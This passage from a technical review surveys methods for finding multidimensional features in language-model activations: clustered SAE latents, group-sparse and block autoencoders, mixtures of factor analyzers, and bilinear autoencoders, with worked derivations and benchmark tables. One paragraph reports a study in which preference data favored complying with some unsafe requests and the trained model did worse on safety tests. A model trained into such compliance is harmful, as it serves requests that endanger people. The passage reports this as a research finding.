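Two applied studies from 2026 use clusters of latents as units of description, without trying to recover a shape. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) wanted to predict what a language model would learn from preference data, which are pairs of responses with one marked as better. Individual latents were often too specific for this, so they clustered latents by activation statistics. For their overall view of the data, they used normalized mutual information instead of Ising couplings and obtained 814 clusters. Mutual information also increases when latents tend not to fire together, but only slightly if they are rarely active.

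They measured which clusters were more active in the preferred responses, and predicted that training would make the model express those clusters more. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B on the data and measured how its responses changed. The predictions explained 90% of the variation between clusters overall, and 58% for particular kinds of prompt. The clusters also showed that the data favored complying with some unsafe requests, and the trained model did worse on standard safety tests. These results show that the clusters can predict behavior, but the experiment did not test whether any cluster covers a manifold.

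In one of their experiments, splitting was an advantage. The researchers tried to stop the model from learning one formatting habit, such as bold text, without affecting others, such as emoji or tables. Methods based on linear probes tended to suppress formatting in general. Methods based on SAE latents had fewer side effects but also reduced the target habit less. This was perhaps because the SAE had split the habit across latents and the methods used only some of them.

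In the second study, *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) trained an SAE with 384 latents on a self-driving planner that uses a front camera, the car's recent motion and an instruction to go left, right or straight. They discarded latents that were active on fewer than 0.5% or more than 50% of scenes. They then linked pairs of the remaining latents whose on-off activity had a correlation of at least 0.35 and took the connected components as clusters. This gave four clusters, of 64, 36, 34 and 27 latents. One corresponded to left turns, one to right turns, one to driving straight slowly and one to driving straight fast.

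Gagvani and colleagues assigned each scene to its most active cluster and recovered the route instruction with 98.3% accuracy. However, the instruction is one of the planner's inputs, so the clusters recovered something the model had been given. Speed is also available to the planner through the car's recent motion. The clusters were fairly robust to the choice of clustering algorithm, since a different one placed 94.3% of the latents in the same groups. But lowering the correlation threshold to 0.20 merged nearly all of them into one group. The researchers also changed the planner's behavior by steering individual latents, but they did not test whether the clusters have causal effects.

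This method links only latents with positive correlations, so it separates latents that exclude one another. One of the two clusters for driving straight covers slow speeds and the other covers fast speeds, even though speed is continuous. If the planner represents speed along a single manifold, a method that also used negative couplings might have joined the two clusters.

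## Group penalties in sparse autoencoders: a negative result and a multimodal use

Regrouping latents after training repairs a dictionary that has already split its features. An SAE might avoid the splitting by learning groups during training. Josh Engels, who had led the work on calendar circles, tried this with Logan Riggs and Jannik Brinkmann in the summer of 2024, and they gave up after about three months. Engels (2025) described their attempts in *Negative Results on Group SAEs*, posted on LessWrong on 6 May, after several other researchers had expressed interest in the idea.

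### What the group penalty rewards

The team divided the latents into groups of equal size before training and replaced the L1 penalty with the group norm, the sum of the groups' Euclidean lengths. Earlier researchers had used this penalty successfully on handwritten digits and ImageNet photographs.

The penalty is smaller when two active latents share a group, so it favors groups whose members are active together. For latents that are never active together, the penalty is the same whether or not they share a group. If an SAE has tiled a circle, putting tiles from opposite sides into the same group therefore doesn't reduce the penalty.

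### Artificial circles

The team first used artificial data with 1,600 ellipses in a 200-dimensional space. Each ellipse consisted of the points $a\cos\theta + b\sin\theta$, where $a$ and $b$ were random unit vectors. Each ellipse had a 1% chance of contributing a random point to a given data point, so each data point was the sum of about 16 such points. The planes of the ellipses would need 3,200 dimensions to avoid overlapping, so in 200 dimensions they overlapped heavily.

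Two ordinary SAEs, with 12,800 and 25,600 latents, found the planes but recovered only about half the variance. The larger SAE learned about twice as many directions per plane, so its extra latents split the same ellipses more finely. Engels hoped that a grouped SAE would stop at four directions per plane, one for each end of two axes.

The team then trained SAEs with groups of two. The two directions in each group lay in the same plane, but they were copies of each other because the penalty is lower for duplicates. If decoder directions have length 1, two identical latents can reconstruct a point at distance 1 along their shared direction by contributing half each, which gives a group norm of $\sqrt{0.5^2 + 0.5^2} \approx 0.71$. For a perpendicular pair, the group norm is 1 for any point at that distance in the quadrant between them. Duplicates therefore receive a smaller penalty, even though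 they cover only one direction. Penalizing positive dot products within a group fixed this and made the two directions perpendicular.

The SAE also learned several groups for each plane, a problem the team never really solved. Some repetition was unavoidable because activations could not be negative. A group with two perpendicular directions therefore covers only a quarter of the plane, so it takes four groups to cover every point with a single active group.

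### Results on GPT-2

The team next trained group SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, where Engels and colleagues had earlier found circles for days, months and years. At the same sparsity, the group SAEs explained slightly more variance than an ordinary ReLU SAE and preserved the model's predictions slightly better. Engels is unsure whether this improvement was to be expected or even desirable, and notes that ReLU SAEs were no longer close to the state of the art. The team saw no improvement with TopK, which worked especially badly, or with a gated version, which computes separately whether a latent is active and how strongly. They did not investigate either much further.

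They examined the groups in three ways:

- They measured how often the two latents in a group were active together. The Jaccard similarity, which is the number of inputs that activate both latents divided by the number that activate at least one, was very high for many groups.
- They looked at activations in the planes of individual groups. Some planes seemed somewhat interpretable, but none showed a striking two-dimensional structure. Engels thinks that clustering the latents of an ordinary SAE might have found the same examples.
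- They tested whether the groups captured known circles. They collected activations for text ending in the name of a month, selected 25 of the latents that were active, and rebuilt the activations from those alone. Both the group SAE and the ordinary SAE produced a circle in the third and fourth principal components.

The third test showed some effect of grouping. Many latents in the group SAE responded to several neighboring months, while those in the ordinary SAE mostly responded to one. About half of the 25 latents from the group SAE had their partner in the same set of 25. But both SAEs still needed many latents to span the planes for weekdays and months. The penalty changed how the latents covered the circle, but it did not lead a single group to represent the whole circle.

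### Judging whether a group is a feature

Engels thinks it is unclear how to measure success, because researchers know the true geometry of only a few features, such as the calendar circles. Grouping one-dimensional features that are merely correlated, such as legal vocabulary and formal tone, reduces the penalty just as grouping two coordinates of an irreducible feature does. A high Jaccard similarity therefore shows that the penalty has grouped latents as intended, but not that a group is a multidimensional feature.

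Engels also expects Matryoshka SAEs and various clustering methods to be hard to beat. Matryoshka training reduces absorption without groups, and clustering had already found the calendar circles. The reported comparisons were with ordinary SAEs, so they do not show whether a group penalty improves on either alternative.

More fundamentally, dictionary learning may not suit the problem at all. In a model's embedding layer, every token has one fixed vector, so an SAE with one latent per token can reconstruct each vector perfectly using a single latent. Yet Engels suspects that these vectors form many more multidimensional structures than there are tokens. A word can belong to several of them, as "May" could belong to both a circle of months and a set of first names. Riggs favored an approach based on circuits, which would also consider how the model uses its features.

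Two replies to the post add to these doubts. One commenter had also concluded, though without a complete argument, that compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, was a poor fit for this problem. Another had briefly tried using group sparsity to learn hierarchies of features and had also struggled to make it work on artificial data. They suggested learning a separate direction for what a group's members share and removing it from each member. They still expected group sparsity to be useful because of its strong record in sparse coding.

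### Choosing the groups

Fixed-size groups are a poor match for features of different dimensions, since some features may need more than two dimensions and most may need only one. A latent might also belong in several groups, since the activations for weekdays vary in more directions than the two that show the circle.

Training cannot easily correct a bad grouping either. Two latents in different groups might have a lower penalty if they were together, but gradient descent cannot gradually move them into the same group. Engels tested this by training an SAE on artificial data, shuffling the learned directions among the groups, and resuming training. The resumed training did not rearrange them into the correct groups.

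The team considered several ways to learn the groups:

- The simplest was to reassign latents at intervals according to their Jaccard similarity, but they never tried it.
- Brinkmann proposed treating any run of consecutive active latents as a group. Engels believes Brinkmann tried this without promising results.
- Engels proposed giving each latent a position on a low-dimensional map and letting nearby latents form groups.

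Engels tested the map on artificial items before applying it to an SAE. Training pulled items that occurred together to within a distance of 0.1 and pushed others at least 1 apart. This worked for 100 items when different groups never occurred together. When each pair occurred independently with 10% probability, partners still ended up close together, but chance combinations of pairs bent the map into a ring.

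These experiments do not establish whether group sparsity itself caused the negative result. The team combined a ReLU activation function, which rules out negative activities, with groups of two and a penalty on group lengths, and did not vary these choices one at a time. The problem they diagnosed most clearly was the duplicate directions, which disappeared when the team penalized them. Later designs select whole blocks directly, and some also allow negative activities.

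Fel and colleagues argue that a rectifier restricts a block to a cone instead of its full subspace. They modified SMixAE, another autoencoder with multidimensional units, to allow negative activations and keep only the blocks with the largest norms. The share of variance it recovered from artificial manifolds rose from about 0.71 to 0.85. However, they made both changes at once and in a different architecture, so the result does not show which choice limited the group SAEs on GPT-2.

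### Groups across images and captions

Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli (2026) used the same penalty for a different purpose in *Decomposing Multimodal Embedding Spaces with Group-Sparse Autoencoders*, which appeared at ICLR 2026 as *Learning multimodal dictionary decompositions with group-sparse autoencoders*. They applied it to CLIP, a model that maps images and text into a shared space and places an image near its caption. They wanted to prevent split dictionaries, in which an SAE uses one latent for cats in pictures and another for cats in text.

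Let $z$ be the list of latent activities for an image and $w$ the list for its caption. The added penalty is

$$\sum_i \sqrt{z_i^2 + w_i^2},$$

so each group contains the activities of a single latent on the two paired inputs. If the image and the caption each activate a different latent with strength 1, the penalty is 2. If they activate the same latent, it is about 1.41. In the GPT-2 experiments, the same saving encouraged two latents to be active on one input. Here it encourages two inputs to activate one latent.

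Each latent in these groups still has one decoder direction, so the method aligns a one-dimensional concept across modalities (kinds of input, such as images and text) rather than representing a multidimensional one. It has no mechanism to prevent a circular feature from being split among separate latents.

Kaushik and colleagues also prove that a split dictionary for aligned embeddings can be turned into one in which every pair shares at least one latent. The construction allows one extra active latent per input and adds a new direction for every pair in the data, so the proof doesn't show that a dictionary of practical size can achieve this sharing.

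The full method adds cross-modal masking. During training, it randomly disables the same latents for an image and its caption before TopK selects the active ones, so both selections come from the same remaining latents. This further encourages sharing and gives otherwise unused latents a chance to become active.

Kaushik and colleagues trained SAEs with 8,192 latents, 32 of them active per input, on CLIP and on CLAP, a similar model for audio and text. They used zero-shot classification to test alignment. This method compares the latent activities for an image or sound with those for each class name and chooses the closest match. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

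| Test | Standard TopK SAE | Group penalty | Group penalty and masking | Original embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 images | 65.7 | 80.8 | 84.2 | 91.6 |
| CIFAR-100 images | 41.8 | 52.6 | 55.4 | 68.7 |
| ImageNet images | 30.3 | 35.4 | 37.3 | 68.6 |
| Music genres | 37.6 | 70.5 | 67.2 | 71.0 |
| Musical instruments | 26.5 | 30.3 | 35.4 | 33.9 |

The group penalty accounts for most of the gain on four of the five tests. Masking usually adds a little more, although it reduced accuracy on music genres. A Matryoshka SAE reached only 18.5% on ImageNet, but this is weak evidence about the baselines Engels was worried about, because the test measures alignment between modalities, not recovery of multidimensional features.

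The size of the benefit depends on the model. On SigLIP 2, another image-text model, the number of latents active for both modalities rose from 3,206 out of 12,288 to 6,584 with the group penalty and to 6,972 with masking, but accuracy on ImageNet rose only from 45.1% to 48.1%.

### When the two directions differ

Sharing a latent between images and text works best if a concept has the same direction in both. Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Concept, Different Directions*, found that the directions often differ. They trained separate SAEs on images and captions and identified the latents for 65 kinds of object. The average cosine distance between corresponding directions was 0.511, or a cosine similarity of about 0.49.

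They worked out the consequences for a simplified SAE and a single concept whose image and text directions have cosine similarity $\rho$. If the concept always has strength 1 and the group penalty has weight $\lambda$, the total losses are

$$\text{separate latents: } 2\lambda, \qquad \text{shared latent: } (1-\rho) + \lambda\sqrt{1+\rho}.$$

Separate latents reconstruct both inputs exactly but incur the full penalty. A shared latent points midway between the two directions, which lowers the penalty but causes an error of $(1-\rho)/2$ on each input. At $\rho = 0.49$, sharing gives a lower total loss when $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.65, but it discards about a quarter of each input's squared length. Above about 1.22, leaving the concept out gives the lowest total loss. The two original directions span a plane, so in this case the group penalty replaces a two-dimensional description with a one-dimensional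 one.

Lee and colleagues proposed keeping the separate SAEs and matching their latents after training by how strongly their activities correlate on paired inputs. They compared this with the group penalty on CLIP embeddings, using the same total number of parameters. The group penalty raised ImageNet accuracy from 15.7% for an ordinary shared SAE to 26.6%, but increased the reconstruction error from 0.090 to 0.105. Matching separate SAEs gave a similar accuracy of 25.1% with an error of 0.089. It also ranked a correct caption first for 16.0% of images, compared with 7.1% for the group penalty.

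## Splitting activation space into local regions

Group penalties are meant to keep related directions together, but the SAE still describes an activation as a sum of directions. If activations form clusters, an activation can also be described by its cluster and its position within that cluster. Each cluster has its own center and a few directions of its own. *From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to language models with a mixture of factor analyzers (MFA), a statistical model that Ghahramani and Hinton described in 1996.

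### Reading a region and a position

An MFA is a recipe for generating data. It first picks one of $K$ regions, choosing region $k$ with probability $\pi_k$, and then produces

$$x = \mu_k + W_k z + \epsilon .$$

Here $\mu_k$ is the center of the region. The columns of $W_k$, called loadings, are the directions in which activations in that region mostly vary, and $z$ holds random coordinates along them. The noise $\epsilon$ is independent in each dimension, with variances $\Psi$ that all regions share. Each region is therefore a Gaussian with covariance $C_k = W_k W_k^\top + \Psi$.

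To find the region of a given activation, one runs the recipe backward with Bayes' theorem:

$$R_k(x) = \frac{\pi_k\, \mathcal{N}(x \mid \mu_k, C_k)}{\sum_i \pi_i\, \mathcal{N}(x \mid \mu_i, C_i)} .$$

This number, the responsibility, is the probability that region $k$ produced $x$. The position inside the region is the best estimate of the coordinates,

$$\hat z_k = (I + W_k^\top \Psi^{-1} W_k)^{-1} W_k^\top \Psi^{-1} (x - \mu_k),$$

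and the reconstruction averages the regions' own reconstructions, $\mu_k + W_k \hat z_k$, with the responsibilities as weights.

A point can belong mostly to a region whose center is not the nearest. Suppose two equally common regions lie in a plane. Region A is centered at (0, 0) and has a standard deviation of 5 horizontally and 1 vertically. Region B is centered at (5, 3) and has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The point (5, 0) is closer to B's center, but A's responsibility for it is about 92% because the point lies along the direction in which A varies most. If the noise variance is 1, A reconstructs the point as (4.8, 0), because the model treats a little of the point's offset from A's center as noise.

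Rotating the loadings within the subspace they span leaves $C_k$ unchanged, so only the subspace is meaningful, not the individual loadings.

### Training on Gemma and Llama

Shafran and colleagues trained twelve MFAs, one for each combination of four layers (two each from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B) and three sizes (about 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions). Every region had ten loadings. They initialized the centers by running K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, on 4 million activations, and initialized the loadings at random. They then used gradient descent on 100 million activations to adjust all the parameters so that the data became as probable as possible under the model. They used no sparsity penalty, because choosing a region already makes the description short.

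The short description loses some accuracy. Shafran and colleagues write that public SAEs had a lower reconstruction error in all settings, but their own figures show this in eight of the twelve comparisons. One exception is layer 8 of Llama, where the MFAs had errors of 0.004 to 0.005 and the SAE had 0.023. The ten loadings removed roughly a quarter to a third of the error left by K-means, which replaces each activation with the nearest center.

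Some regions are broad, such as one in Llama for genres of fiction, with loadings that separate fantasy, television series and detective stories. Others are narrow, such as one for the word "National", with loadings that distinguish historic registers, sports leagues and political committees. In Gemma, larger MFAs had mostly narrow regions, while in Llama the regions stayed mostly broad even when there were 32,000 of them. The researchers also had a language model classify individual loadings as semantic or syntactic. These labels are less reliable, because the loadings could be rotated and the human annotators who checked a sample agreed only weakly with one another (Cohen's kappa of 0.29, where 1 is perfect agreement).

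Many themes extend over several regions. For example, separate regions for happiness and surprise belong to a larger neighborhood of emotions. In the MFAs with 8,000 regions, a language model compared 670 regions with their three nearest neighbors. At least one neighbor shared the region's theme in 61% of cases, and all three did in 20%. An MFA therefore covers a large or curved concept with several flat patches, much as an SAE tiles a circle with latents. A ten-dimensional patch can cover more of a manifold than a one-dimensional latent, but the patches still have to be joined after training. Shafran and colleagues do this by linking regions whose centers are close.

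The researchers also compared how much of each method's reconstructions is interpretable. They took 50 activations for each method, split each reconstruction into its parts and weighted the parts by length. Interpretable parts made up 96% of the total for MFA and 29% for SAEs. The comparison favors MFA in several ways. An MFA reconstruction has just two parts, a center and an offset, and the center is longer because it includes whatever all activations have in common. Annotators judged the MFA offset by whether an activation's neighbors shared a concept, while a language model judged each SAE latent by whether an existing description fitted the context.

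### Locating variables

If regions and positions match something the model uses, changing them should change its answers predictably. Shafran and colleagues tested this on two tasks from MIB, a benchmark for interpretability methods. In RAVEL, a method has to isolate one attribute of an entity (its continent, country or language). In MCQA, it has to isolate the position of the correct answer in a multiple-choice question. A procedure called desiderata-based masking (DBM) selects a few of the MFA's components, and the score is the accuracy of interventions that use only those components.

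The baselines were PCA, SAEs, DBM without an MFA, and distributed alignment search (DAS), a strong supervised method that learns the relevant subspace from the task.

| Model | Task | MFA | SAE | PCA | DAS | DBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Continent | 85.7 | 71.7 | 70.0 | 84.2 | 69.7 |
| | Language | 64.0 | 58.9 | 56.0 | 69.7 | 58.0 |
| | Country | 60.0 | 56.1 | 53.0 | 67.7 | 65.0 |
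| | MCQA | 80.2 | 64.9 | 77.9 | 92.0 | 82.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Continent | 81.6 | 70.6 | 74.0 | 81.1 | 78.1 |
| | Language | 67.3 | 56.8 | 57.0 | 69.1 | 63.1 |
| | Country | 62.8 | 57.6 | 54.0 | 64.1 | 60.4 |
| | MCQA | 70.5 | 65.6 | 74.3 | 91.7 | 75.0 |

MFA beat the SAEs on all eight tests and DAS on the two continent tests. For each layer, the researchers trained new, smaller MFAs than those described above on the benchmark's own training data, with 25 or 50 regions for RAVEL and 100 or 250 for MCQA, and reported results for the best settings. The SAEs were general-purpose, so some of MFA's lead over them may come from training on the benchmark's data.

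Two further tests separate the contributions of the regions and the positions within them. On RAVEL, a single factor analyzer, which has only one region, scored as well as the full MFA. Using only the centers also worked about as well, at least in Gemma. The RAVEL results therefore don't show that dividing the space is necessary. On MCQA, however, the single factor analyzer reached only about 35% in both models, and using only the centers cut Gemma's score from 80% to 39%. The method needs both several regions and the positions within them on that task.

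### Steering toward a center

To steer a model toward a region's theme, Shafran and colleagues moved the activation part of the way to the center:

$$x' = (1-\alpha)\,x + \alpha\,\mu_k .$$

This differs from ordinary steering, which adds a direction to the existing activation. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, the center completely replaces the original activation.

The researchers tested 250 randomly chosen centers or SAE latents at each of two layers per model. For each one, the model completed the phrase "I think that" eight times at each of 15 intervention strengths. GPT-4o-mini rated the completions from 0 to 2 for how well they expressed the target concept and for fluency, and the researchers combined the two ratings and kept the best strength. MFA's median score was roughly double that of the SAEs in Gemma and about a third higher in Llama, except at Llama's layer 8. In most settings, MFA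 also beat difference-in-means, which steers along the difference between average activations with and without a concept. Prompting the model for the concept and ReFT-R1, a supervised method, both did better than all of these.

Increasing the number of regions brought no consistent gain. The comparison with SAEs is also complicated because each method was scored on expressing its own concepts. A randomly chosen region may have a broader theme than a randomly chosen latent, and a broad theme is easier to mention in a short text. The scores cover only the regions' centers, so they do not test whether moving within a region steers the model along a curved feature.

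### Choosing one region and adding several features

Fel and colleagues raise the main objection to MFA, which is that a mixture assumes a single region produced each activation. Under superposition, an activation is instead the sum of several features. The two assumptions lead to different reconstructions even in a very small example.

Suppose the days of the week lie on a circle of radius 1 in one plane, and colors lie on another such circle in a perpendicular plane. In a sentence about a green door on a Tuesday, the activation might be

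$$x = \underbrace{(0.6,\ 0.8,\ 0,\ 0)}_{\text{Tuesday}} + \underbrace{(0,\ 0,\ 0.8,\ 0.6)}_{\text{green}} = (0.6,\ 0.8,\ 0.8,\ 0.6).$$

Now take an MFA with one region for each circle, both centered on the origin. Ignoring the slight shrinkage due to noise, the day region reconstructs only the first part and the color region only the second. The activation fits both equally well, so each has a responsibility of one half, and the reconstruction is the average:

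$$\hat x = (0.3,\ 0.4,\ 0.4,\ 0.3).$$

Both features come out at half strength, and a quarter of the squared length is missing. Any other weights that add up to 1 make the error larger, and giving all the weight to one region loses half of the squared length. A block dictionary would reconstruct the activation exactly by using both planes at full strength. The responsibilities are also misleading if read as strengths, because one half here means that the two regions are equally likely under the model to have produced the activation, even though both features are present.

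A trained MFA could handle this case, since a single region with four loadings can contain both planes. But the number of combinations becomes a problem when there are many features. If 100 circles lie in perpendicular planes and any four can occur together, there are 3,921,225 possible sets of four. A region with ten loadings can contain five planes, which covers five of these sets. Reconstructing every combination exactly would take at least 784,245 regions, whereas a block dictionary needs 100 blocks. An MFA also learns each region's loadings separately. If days vary in the same way in recipes and in sports reports, an MFA with a region for each kind of text learns that variation twice, and nothing in the model marks the two copies as the same feature.

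Fel and colleagues confirmed that the subspaces themselves can be useful. On artificial sums of manifolds, they recovered 0.88 of the variance by adding the best-fitting subspaces, compared with 0.38 by averaging them. They call this a heuristic because it drops the assumption the MFA was trained on. They suggest, but do not develop, a version whose generative model activates several factors at once.

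The objection is weaker if we treat a region as describing the whole activation. Real text does not contain every combination of features, so an MFA needs regions only for the combinations that occur, and it can approximate many of those. A center summarizes a typical combination. Moving toward a center steers a model well, possibly because activations occur near it, whereas adding a single direction may lead to a place where none do. For someone who wants to know what kind of context the model is processing, the region may be more useful than a list of a hundred latents.

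The mixture handles new combinations of features poorly. Shafran and colleagues acknowledge that it still assigns an activation unlike anything in the training data to one of its regions, even if none fits. A very low probability under the whole mixture could flag such an activation, but it would not identify which familiar features had combined.

### SMixAE and its small autoencoders

SMixAE, which Francel proposed for language models in *SMixAE* (2026), also has many local units, but several of them can contribute to one activation. Each unit, or expert, is a small autoencoder with a narrow bottleneck. As Fel and colleagues describe it, the design works as follows:

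1. A linear map with an offset turns the activation into a long list of numbers, and a LeakyReLU function shrinks the negative ones without removing them.
2. The list is divided among the experts, and each expert compresses its share to a few coordinates.
3. The experts with the longest coordinate vectors across a batch of inputs stay active, and the rest are set to zero.
4. Each active expert expands its coordinates again, and a decoder shared by all experts produces the reconstruction.

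An expert's bottleneck can hold the coordinates of a curved feature. In the example above, one expert could represent the day and another the color, and the decoder would combine them. Selection across a batch works as in BatchTopK.

In practice, SMixAE only partly separates summed manifolds. Fel and colleagues say that Francel's paper already reported its failure on an artificial version of this task. Their argument that a rectifier confines a block to a cone does not strictly apply to SMixAE, because its LeakyReLU lets negative values through and the compression that follows can produce coordinates of either sign. The LeakyReLU can still distort one feature's contribution when another is present, because it acts on sums of both before the experts compress them.

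### Bilinear autoencoders

A latent that is active everywhere on a circle has to respond to the distance from the center, which no single linear reading can measure. Bilinear autoencoders solve this by multiplying linear readings together. In the version that Dooms and Gauderis describe in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025), each latent is the product of two readings,

$$f_j(x) = (l_j \cdot x)(r_j \cdot x),$$

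and the decoder reconstructs all the pairwise products of the activation's coordinates instead of the coordinates themselves. The reconstruction is linear in these products, so much of the usual algebra still applies.

One product of this kind cannot pick out a circle, because the points where it has a given positive value form a hyperbola or a pair of lines. The sum of two squares can. For the activation above, $x_1^2 + x_2^2$ equals 1 on every day of the week, whatever the color. Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, use latents that are low-rank quadratic forms,

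$$f_j(x) = x^\top Q_j\, x ,$$

where the matrix $Q_j$ has only a few independent directions. A single latent can then contain the whole sum of squares. The matrix also shows which subspace the latent reads and whether it treats all directions there alike, so one can study its geometry without running any text through the model.

The value of such a latent shows that a day is present but not which one. Finding the day requires projecting the activation onto the subspace of $Q_j$ and checking its position there. Products also lose the overall sign, since $x$ and $-x$ give the same result. On a circle of months centered on the origin, January and July would therefore have the same products. Adding a component that is constant across months would remove the ambiguity, because its products with the circle's coordinates change sign between January and July.

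Dooms and colleagues trained autoencoders with different geometric assumptions and found that the autoencoders recovered the same input subspace with different dictionary entries. This fits evidence that ordinary SAEs can learn different individual directions across training runs but still cover a similar region. The researchers showed how to use the method to discover manifolds, with an interactive viewer for Qwen 3.5, an open language model.

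They also argue that quadratic latents challenge the standard linear representation hypothesis, because these latents can detect concepts that linear latents cannot. As with the calendar circles, this challenges the assumption that features are one-dimensional more than the assumption that they are linear, because the day and the color in the example still combine by addition. When the encoder is linear and has no offset, the squared length of a block's coordinates is also a quadratic function of the activation, so a block can detect a circle in the same way as a quadratic latent. The block's separate coordinates also preserve the angle.

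## Subspace-aware sparse autoencoders on GPT-2 and Mistral-7B

Dalili and Mahdavi designed the subspace-aware sparse autoencoder (SASA), a block dictionary for language models. SASA selects whole blocks directly and lets their coordinates be negative, unlike the group SAEs that Engels et al. abandoned. Dalili and Mahdavi also proved two results about why an ordinary SAE splits a multidimensional feature.

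### The covering theorem

Suppose a feature occupies a $d$-dimensional subspace, and consider only its occurrences of length $t$. An SAE has $N$ decoder directions and may use at most $k$ of them on any one occurrence. It covers the feature to within $\varepsilon$ if every occurrence lies within that distance of the span of some $k$ directions. For $k < d$, Dalili and Mahdavi prove that this requires

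$$N \ge C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k},$$

where $C$ depends on $d$, $k$ and how large a patch of directions the feature fills. Once $k$ reaches $d$, a basis of $d$ directions reconstructs everything exactly.

The proof compares areas. Any $k$ directions span a flat slice of the feature's subspace, and the points within $\varepsilon$ of that slice form a band on the sphere of radius $t$. Each band covers at most a constant times $(\varepsilon/t)^{d-k}$ of the sphere's area. With $N$ directions there are at most about $N^k$ bands, which must together cover the feature, so $N^k$ must be at least a constant times $(t/\varepsilon)^{d-k}$. Taking the $k$-th root gives the theorem's lower bound on $N$.

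For a six-dimensional feature, the number of latents allowed at once makes an enormous difference:

| Active latents $k$ | Exponent | Growth of the bound when the error must be ten times smaller |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 100,000-fold |
| 2 | 2 | 100-fold |
| 3 | 1 | 10-fold |
| 5 | 0.2 | 1.6-fold |
| 6 | – | none, since six directions suffice |

The exponent is 1 for a flat circle covered by single latents, which is consistent with the worst errors calculated earlier for 4 to 32 latents.

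The theorem assumes that the feature fills a patch of the sphere in its subspace, so it applies to fewer cases than the table might suggest. A ring of months that bends through ten dimensions does not fill such a patch because it is a curve. The number of single latents needed to cover a curve grows as $1/\varepsilon$, regardless of the subspace's dimension.

Dalili and Mahdavi extend the bound to sums of features by adding noise and interference to the permitted error. In that version, $k$ counts all the latents active on the input, including those that serve other features, so the theorem does not apply to an SAE with 60 active latents unless some feature has more than 60 dimensions. In practice, the number of active latents available per feature is probably what matters. In the earlier experiment on artificial data, TopK began to use hundreds of latents on 16-dimensional features when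 the number of active latents fell to about eight per feature.

A test on GPT-2 is consistent with the theorem but is only weak evidence for it. The researchers took 35 decoder directions for temporal words and reconstructed each temporal activation with the single best direction. The largest error fell slowly as they added directions. They estimated that the feature has ten dimensions, in which case the theorem implies that the error can fall no faster than $N^{-1/9}$, where $N$ is the number of directions. At that rate, going from one direction to 35 would reduce the error by a factor of only about 1.5, and many other slow declines would look the same over so short a range.

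### What an L1 penalty rewards

The second result concerns what SAEs with an L1 penalty learn in training, which the number of directions needed for accurate reconstruction does not determine. It assumes a feature spread evenly over a sphere and a decoder that already contains an orthogonal basis of the feature's subspace. The loss is half the squared error plus $\lambda$ times the sum of the absolute activations.

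The basis could reconstruct every point exactly, but the penalty makes it cheaper to shrink each coordinate by $\lambda$, which leaves an error of $\lambda$ along every axis. Now add a direction of length 1 that lies between the axes, with coordinates $c$. On part of the sphere, its dot product with the leftover error is $\lambda\|c\|_1$. This is larger than $\lambda$, so using a little of the new direction removes more error than it costs in penalty. On those inputs, the loss falls by at least

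$$\frac{\lambda^2}{2}\left(\|c\|_1 - 1\right)^2 .$$

The loss does not rise on any input, because the new direction can always stay unused. Adding the direction therefore lowers the average loss if $\lambda < t/\sqrt{d}$.

For example, on a circle of radius 1 with $\lambda = 0.1$, the point halfway between the two axes is (0.71, 0.71). Its best code on the basis has activities of 0.61 and 0.61, for a loss of 0.131. A single latent aligned with the point has an activity of 0.9, which lowers the loss to 0.095.

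Dalili and Mahdavi also show that a basis padded with duplicate directions is not a local minimum of the loss, because rotating one duplicate even slightly toward the middle of the other directions lowers it.

Both results assume that every input gets its optimal code, with activities of either sign, while a real SAE computes non-negative activities in a single pass. Both also depend on the L1 penalty, and Dalili and Mahdavi state that they have not proved a similar result for TopK. The argument would not carry over directly, because TopK does not penalize the size of an activity. If TopK can activate $d$ latents for the feature, a basis already reconstructs it with zero error, so an extra direction cannot improve the reconstruction.

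An earlier version of the paper described exponentially many near-parallel directions as the optimum of the SAE objective. The abstract of the latest version claims only that adding directions can lower the loss.

### How SASA works

SASA processes an activation $h$ in three steps:

1. A linear encoder computes $K$ blocks of $r$ coordinates each, $p_k = E_k h$.
2. The autoencoder keeps the $s$ blocks with the greatest Euclidean length and sets the others to zero.
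3. Each remaining block has $r$ decoder directions, the columns of $D_k$. It contributes $D_k p_k$, and the reconstruction $\hat h$ is the sum of these contributions.

Training minimizes

$$\sum_h \|h - \hat h\|_2^2 + \lambda_{\dim} \sum_k \|D_k E_k\|_* .$$

The matrix $D_k E_k$ maps an activation to the block's contribution. Its singular values are the factors by which it stretches along a set of perpendicular directions, and its rank is the number of nonzero singular values. The nuclear norm, written $\|\cdot\|_*$, is the sum of the singular values. Penalizing it shrinks them toward zero, much as an L1 penalty shrinks latents, so a block of width six can become effectively two-dimensional if its feature needs only two dimensions. An auxiliary loss keeps rarely selected blocks from becoming permanently inactive.

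The effect of the nuclear norm is easy to calculate for one block on its own. Let $m$ be the average squared size of the activations sent to the block along some direction, with inputs that go elsewhere counted as zero. The best singular value for this direction minimizes $m(1-w)^2 + \lambda_{\dim} w$, so

$$w = \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{\lambda_{\dim}}{2m}\right).$$

The block therefore drops directions along which its activations vary little. But $m$ is an average over all inputs, so it is also small for features that are strong but rare, and the penalty acts most strongly on rare features.

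### One feature, and sums of features

Dalili and Mahdavi prove that SASA's loss favors keeping a single feature whole. They assume that the feature is spread evenly over a sphere in its subspace, that there is no noise, that blocks are at least as wide as the feature, and that one block is active at a time. If the nuclear-norm weight is positive but not too large, every global minimum sends all inputs to the same block. That block's map is

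$$D_k E_k = \left(1 - \frac{\lambda_{\dim}\, d}{2t^2}\right) P,$$

where $P$ is the projection onto the feature's subspace, and the maps of all the other blocks are zero.

When two blocks share a circle, each still receives points that vary in both dimensions. Each block therefore needs two non-zero singular values, so the penalty counts the same plane twice. With a circle of radius 1 and $\lambda_{\dim} = 0.1$, one block has a loss of 0.19. If one block takes the points nearer the horizontal axis and another takes those nearer the vertical axis, the best possible loss is about 0.33. Without the nuclear norm, both arrangements would reconstruct the circle perfectly and have the same loss.

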